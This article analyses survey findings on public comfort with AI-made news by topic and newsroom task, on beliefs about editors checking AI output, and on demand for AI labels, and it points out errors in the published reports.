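People were less comfortable with AI-made news than with human-made news, a difference Simon and colleagues call the comfort gap. Between news made entirely by AI and news made entirely by humans, the gap was 44 percentage points in 2024 and 50 in 2025. It was widest in the UK and Denmark and narrowest in Japan and Argentina. *Putting the AI cart before the news horse* (2025), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, reports that countries with high trust in news tend to be the least comfortable with AI news, although South Africa ranks near the top for both trust and comfort.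 Perhaps people who trust their news see little to gain from changing how journalists make it. Denmark fits the pattern of high trust and low comfort, but the UK does not, since only about a third of people there trust most news most of the time.

Adults aged 18 to 24 were 8 or 9 points more comfortable than average with every method that involved AI, but their comfort gap was still 39 points. The report's two charts on this age group's comfort wrongly give its sample size as 2,113, which is the size of the whole UK sample. Other charts give 1,272, which must be right because the five age groups add up to 12,217 only with that number. With the correct number, the margin of error for the group's net scores is about 4 points instead of 3, if we again treat the sample as random.

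### Why politics differs from fashion

Fletcher and Nielsen then asked how comfortable people were with news on ten topics if it was made mostly by AI with some human oversight. The table gives the net comfort score for each topic and the gap, in points, between young adults and all respondents.

| Topic | All | Gap | Ages 18–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | −33 | 13 | −20 |
| Crime | −25 | 9 | −16 |
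| International news | −21 | 13 | −8 |
| Local news | −13 | 11 | −2 |
| Business | −11 | 14 | +3 |
| Celebrity or entertainment | −2 | 10 | +8 |
| Science and technology | 0 | 5 | +5 |
| Arts and culture | +2 | 6 | +8 |
| Sports | +5 | 12 | +17 |
| Fashion and beauty | +7 | 8 | +15 |

More people were uncomfortable than comfortable with AI-made news on six of the ten topics, while slightly more were comfortable than uncomfortable on three. One sentence in the report mistakenly says the reverse, that more people were uncomfortable than comfortable "only for a very small number of topics". The report gives the correct count a paragraph later. The Reuters Institute's web version repeats the mistaken sentence.

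Fletcher and Nielsen describe the pattern as a difference between "hard" news, such as politics, and "soft" news, such as fashion. This distinction fits the two ends of the list better than the middle, where science scored slightly higher than celebrity news and much higher than local news. People's comfort may depend more on how much harm a mistake could do. A false report about a crime can ruin someone's reputation, and a slanted one about an election can affect votes, but a wrong football score does little harm. The survey did not ask people for their reasons, so this is a guess, though the 2026 results offer it some support. According to Abu-Fadel, discomfort that year was especially high for commentary and opinion, which consist mostly of the writer's judgement.

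Indifference may also partly explain the positive scores. Between a third and a half of respondents took no side on each topic, and people who never read about fashion have little reason to object to how a website produces fashion news.

### Comfort with particular tasks

Opinion varied even more between newsroom tasks. The table gives the 2024 results for all eleven tasks. It also shows whether respondents thought journalists already used AI for each task "always" or "often", and whether they thought such use needed a label.

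| Task done mostly by AI with some human oversight | Net comfort | Comfortable | Thought it common | Wanted a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing spelling and grammar | +38 | 53% | 43% | 32% |
| Translation | +35 | 51% | 43% | 41% |
| Charts and infographics | +28 | 45% | 38% | 38% |
| Data analysis | +21 | 43% | 40% | 47% |
| Writing a headline | +16 | 38% | 29% | 35% |
| Turning an article into audio or video, or the reverse | +15 | 38% | 30% | 40% |
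| Generic image or illustration | +9 | 35% | 30% | 44% |
| Writing the text of an article | −1 | 31% | 27% | 47% |
| Rewriting an article for different people | −2 | 29% | 28% | 41% |
| Image when no real photograph is available | −13 | 27% | 28% | 49% |
| Artificial presenter or author | −24 | 20% | 17% | 45% |

Fletcher and Nielsen contrast back-end tasks, which the audience does not see directly, with synthetic content such as invented presenters. Visibility cannot fully explain the differences in comfort, because people were fairly comfortable with AI writing headlines, the most visible part of a story. Generic illustrations and pictures used in place of a missing photograph are both visible, and the same software can make both, but the illustrations scored 22 points higher for comfort. Readers may take a picture used in place of a photograph as evidence that something happened, just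 as they may take an artificial presenter for a real person. People seem to object most when AI could mislead them about what is real.

The answers also cast doubt on what the survey measured when it asked about news in general made "mostly by AI with some human oversight". Only 21% were comfortable with news made that way, but 31% were comfortable with AI writing the text of an article under the same condition, and 53% with it correcting the spelling. Only one task, artificial presenters, scored below 21%. Similarly, fewer people were comfortable with a journalist getting "some help from AI" (41%) than with AI checking the spelling, although that is one of the mildest forms of help.

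When a question doesn't specify what AI would do, respondents apparently imagine something worse than most of the tasks an editor would give it. The general figures are therefore best read as a measure of people's attitude to AI in journalism, and an editor deciding on a particular use would learn more from the figures for specific tasks. The task figures are not strictly comparable with one another, because "some human oversight" of a spelling correction takes a glance, while proper oversight of a data analysis may mean redoing it.

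### What people thought newsrooms were already doing

In 2024, 43% of respondents thought journalists always or often used AI for spelling and grammar, 27% for writing articles and 17% for creating artificial presenters or authors. Between 22% and 30% did not know, depending on the task. The German regional newspaper *Express* had invented an author, Klara Indernach, and put that name on articles written with the help of AI. But such cases were rare, and Fletcher and Nielsen suspect that the 17% reflects people's cynicism towards journalism more than what newsrooms were doing.

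The report concludes that more than half of respondents believed news media "at least sometimes" used AI to create images when no real photograph was available, and that more than half believed the same of artificial presenters or authors. Readers cannot check either claim from the printed results, because the chart merges "sometimes" with "rarely". For images, 28% said always or often and 40% said sometimes or rarely, so a majority for "at least sometimes" is quite likely. For presenters or authors, the figures were 17% and 42%, so the claim holds only if almost four in five of the merged group answered "sometimes".

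By 2025, the share who thought journalists regularly used AI had grown by 3 to 8 points for every task. Simon and colleagues see a positive side to these beliefs, because people thought AI was most common in the tasks they were most comfortable with. The correlation across their twelve tasks is very strong, at about 0.97, but it concerns the order of the tasks, not the level of the two percentages. In 2024, creating an image in place of a photograph was the only task for which more people thought AI use was common than were comfortable with it. Beliefs about newsroom use then grew faster than comfort, and by 2025 this was true of six of the same eleven tasks, though by only one point for four of them.

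### Whether editors check the results

In 2024, 32% of respondents thought human editors always or often checked AI output before publishing it, nearly half said "sometimes", "rarely" or "never", and 21% did not know. Fletcher and Nielsen again suggest that cynicism about journalism partly explains this doubt, but concede that the answers may reflect more than attitudes to the news media. The share who said "always" or "often" was lowest in the UK (25%), where trust in news is low, but it was almost as low in Denmark (28%), where trust is much higher, and the difference is small enough to be chance.

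Differences between individuals in the 2025 survey support the cynicism explanation. Among people who strongly trusted the news, 57% thought editors regularly checked AI output, compared with 19% of those who strongly distrusted it. The average for the six countries barely changed, at 33%.

In Denmark, however, the share who thought checking happened regularly rose by 6 points according to Simon and colleagues, or by 8 based on the rounded percentages in their chart. They think the rise may reflect Danish publishers' efforts to promote their responsible use of AI. Over the same period, the share of Danes answering "don't know" fell from 24% to 15%. Some of the doubt in 2024 may therefore have come from not knowing how newsrooms work, which publishers can address more easily than distrust.

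### Labels

Only 5% of respondents in 2024 said that none of the eleven uses needed a label. The other 95% will include some who answered "don't know", a share the printed report omits. At least 49% wanted a label on something, since that many wanted one on images that replace photographs, so no more than 46% can have answered "don't know". When the survey asked about newsroom use with the same list, roughly a quarter did not know. If that was also true here, about 70% wanted at least one label, which is a clear majority but perhaps not the "vast majority" that Fletcher and Nielsen describe.

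For each of the eleven uses of AI, fewer than half of respondents wanted a label. The Reuters Institute interprets this as a lack of consensus about what to label, but the figures can be read another way. The percentages for the eleven uses add up to 459, so the average respondent chose between four and five. If only 70% chose any, those people chose between six and seven each. On that assumption, people who want labels want them on most uses, and the figure for each use stays below half largely because many others have no opinion.

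Demand for labels was only loosely related to discomfort. As many people wanted a label on data analysis as on the text of an article, although they were far more comfortable with AI doing data analysis. About a third wanted to know about AI spell-checking, but only about 15% were uncomfortable with it. Some respondents evidently want labels even for uses they don't object to, rather than only as warnings.

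Experiments can test how labels affect readers by showing some people a story with a label and others the same story without one. Fletcher and Nielsen cite an early study by Toff and Simon, *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"* (2023), as evidence that labels may lower trust even though audiences want them. These findings are compatible, since a person may want to know that AI wrote a story in order to trust it less. If labels reduce trust, a publisher that discloses its use of AI is at a disadvantage to one that doesn't, at least until readers find out about the undisclosed use.

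In 2025, 77% of respondents used news daily, but only 19% said they saw an AI label daily, and another 9% weekly. The share who saw them daily ranged from 6% in the UK to 33% in Japan. Simon reports that in 2026, 24% had seen one in the past week. This may not be a decline from the 28% who saw labels at least weekly in 2025, because the earlier question asked how often people saw them in general. Japan and Argentina, which raised the 2025 average, also carry less weight among the nine countries in 2026 than among the six in 2025.

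On average, only 15% said in 2025 that they always or often came across stories they suspected had been made with the help of AI but not labelled. The figure was 30% in Argentina and 12% in Japan, even though people in the two countries were about equally likely to see labels every day. How often people see labels therefore does not seem to determine how suspicious they are of unlabelled stories.

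### More use without more comfort

Weekly use of generative AI rose from 18% to 51% in the six countries between 2024 and 2026, but comfort with AI-made news did not grow. According to Abu-Fadel, 12% of people in 2026 were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, the same as the year before, and 19% were comfortable with AI-made news that had some human oversight, down 2 points. These figures may cover nine countries instead of six, so the 2-point fall is weak evidence that comfort declined.

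Comfort with news made entirely by journalists rose from 58% to 62% and then, according to fg-zettelkasten, to 67%, which would widen the comfort gap to 55 points. The three new countries are unlikely to account for all of the latest rise, because if the original six had stayed at 62%, the new ones would have had to average 77% to produce a nine-country figure of 67%. People may value human reporting more as AI-made material spreads, though the new education quota may also have affected the result.

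This fits poorly with Fletcher and Nielsen's suggestion that public opinion might become more grounded and "cautiously optimistic" if later users liked the tools as much as early ones did. LaPierre (2024), writing for the media trade site Digital Content Next, concluded more specifically that audience comfort might grow with familiarity.

If becoming a weekly user made a person 15 percentage points more likely to be comfortable with news made entirely by AI, the 33-point increase in weekly use would have added about 5 points to the average, enough for the survey to detect. Instead, the average fell by 2 points. Either using the tools has a much smaller effect on comfort with AI-made news, or something else, such as publicity about AI's mistakes, cancelled it out. The early users may also have already been enthusiasts, in which case their good opinion of the tools would not reliably predict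 how later users felt.

Fletcher and Nielsen were writing about opinion of AI in general, and said it might become more pessimistic in some cases. The 2025 results better support their suggestion that it might become "more grounded". Between 2024 and 2025, the share of people who did not know whether editors check AI output fell in all six countries. Comfort with specific tasks rose by about 1 point on average, but only the rise for headlines, from 38% to 41%, exceeded the institute's 2-point threshold. Comfort with artificial presenters and with artificial images in place of photographs did not rise.

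Using a chatbot may teach people little about AI-made journalism. Someone who asks ChatGPT a question has chosen to use it and can ask again if the answer looks wrong, whereas a reader of an AI-written article depends on the publisher's choices. People's discomfort was also largely with something they had not yet knowingly tried. Even in 2025, 60% said they had not seen an AI-made summary, an AI chatbot, or an AI-made audio or video version on a news site in the past week.
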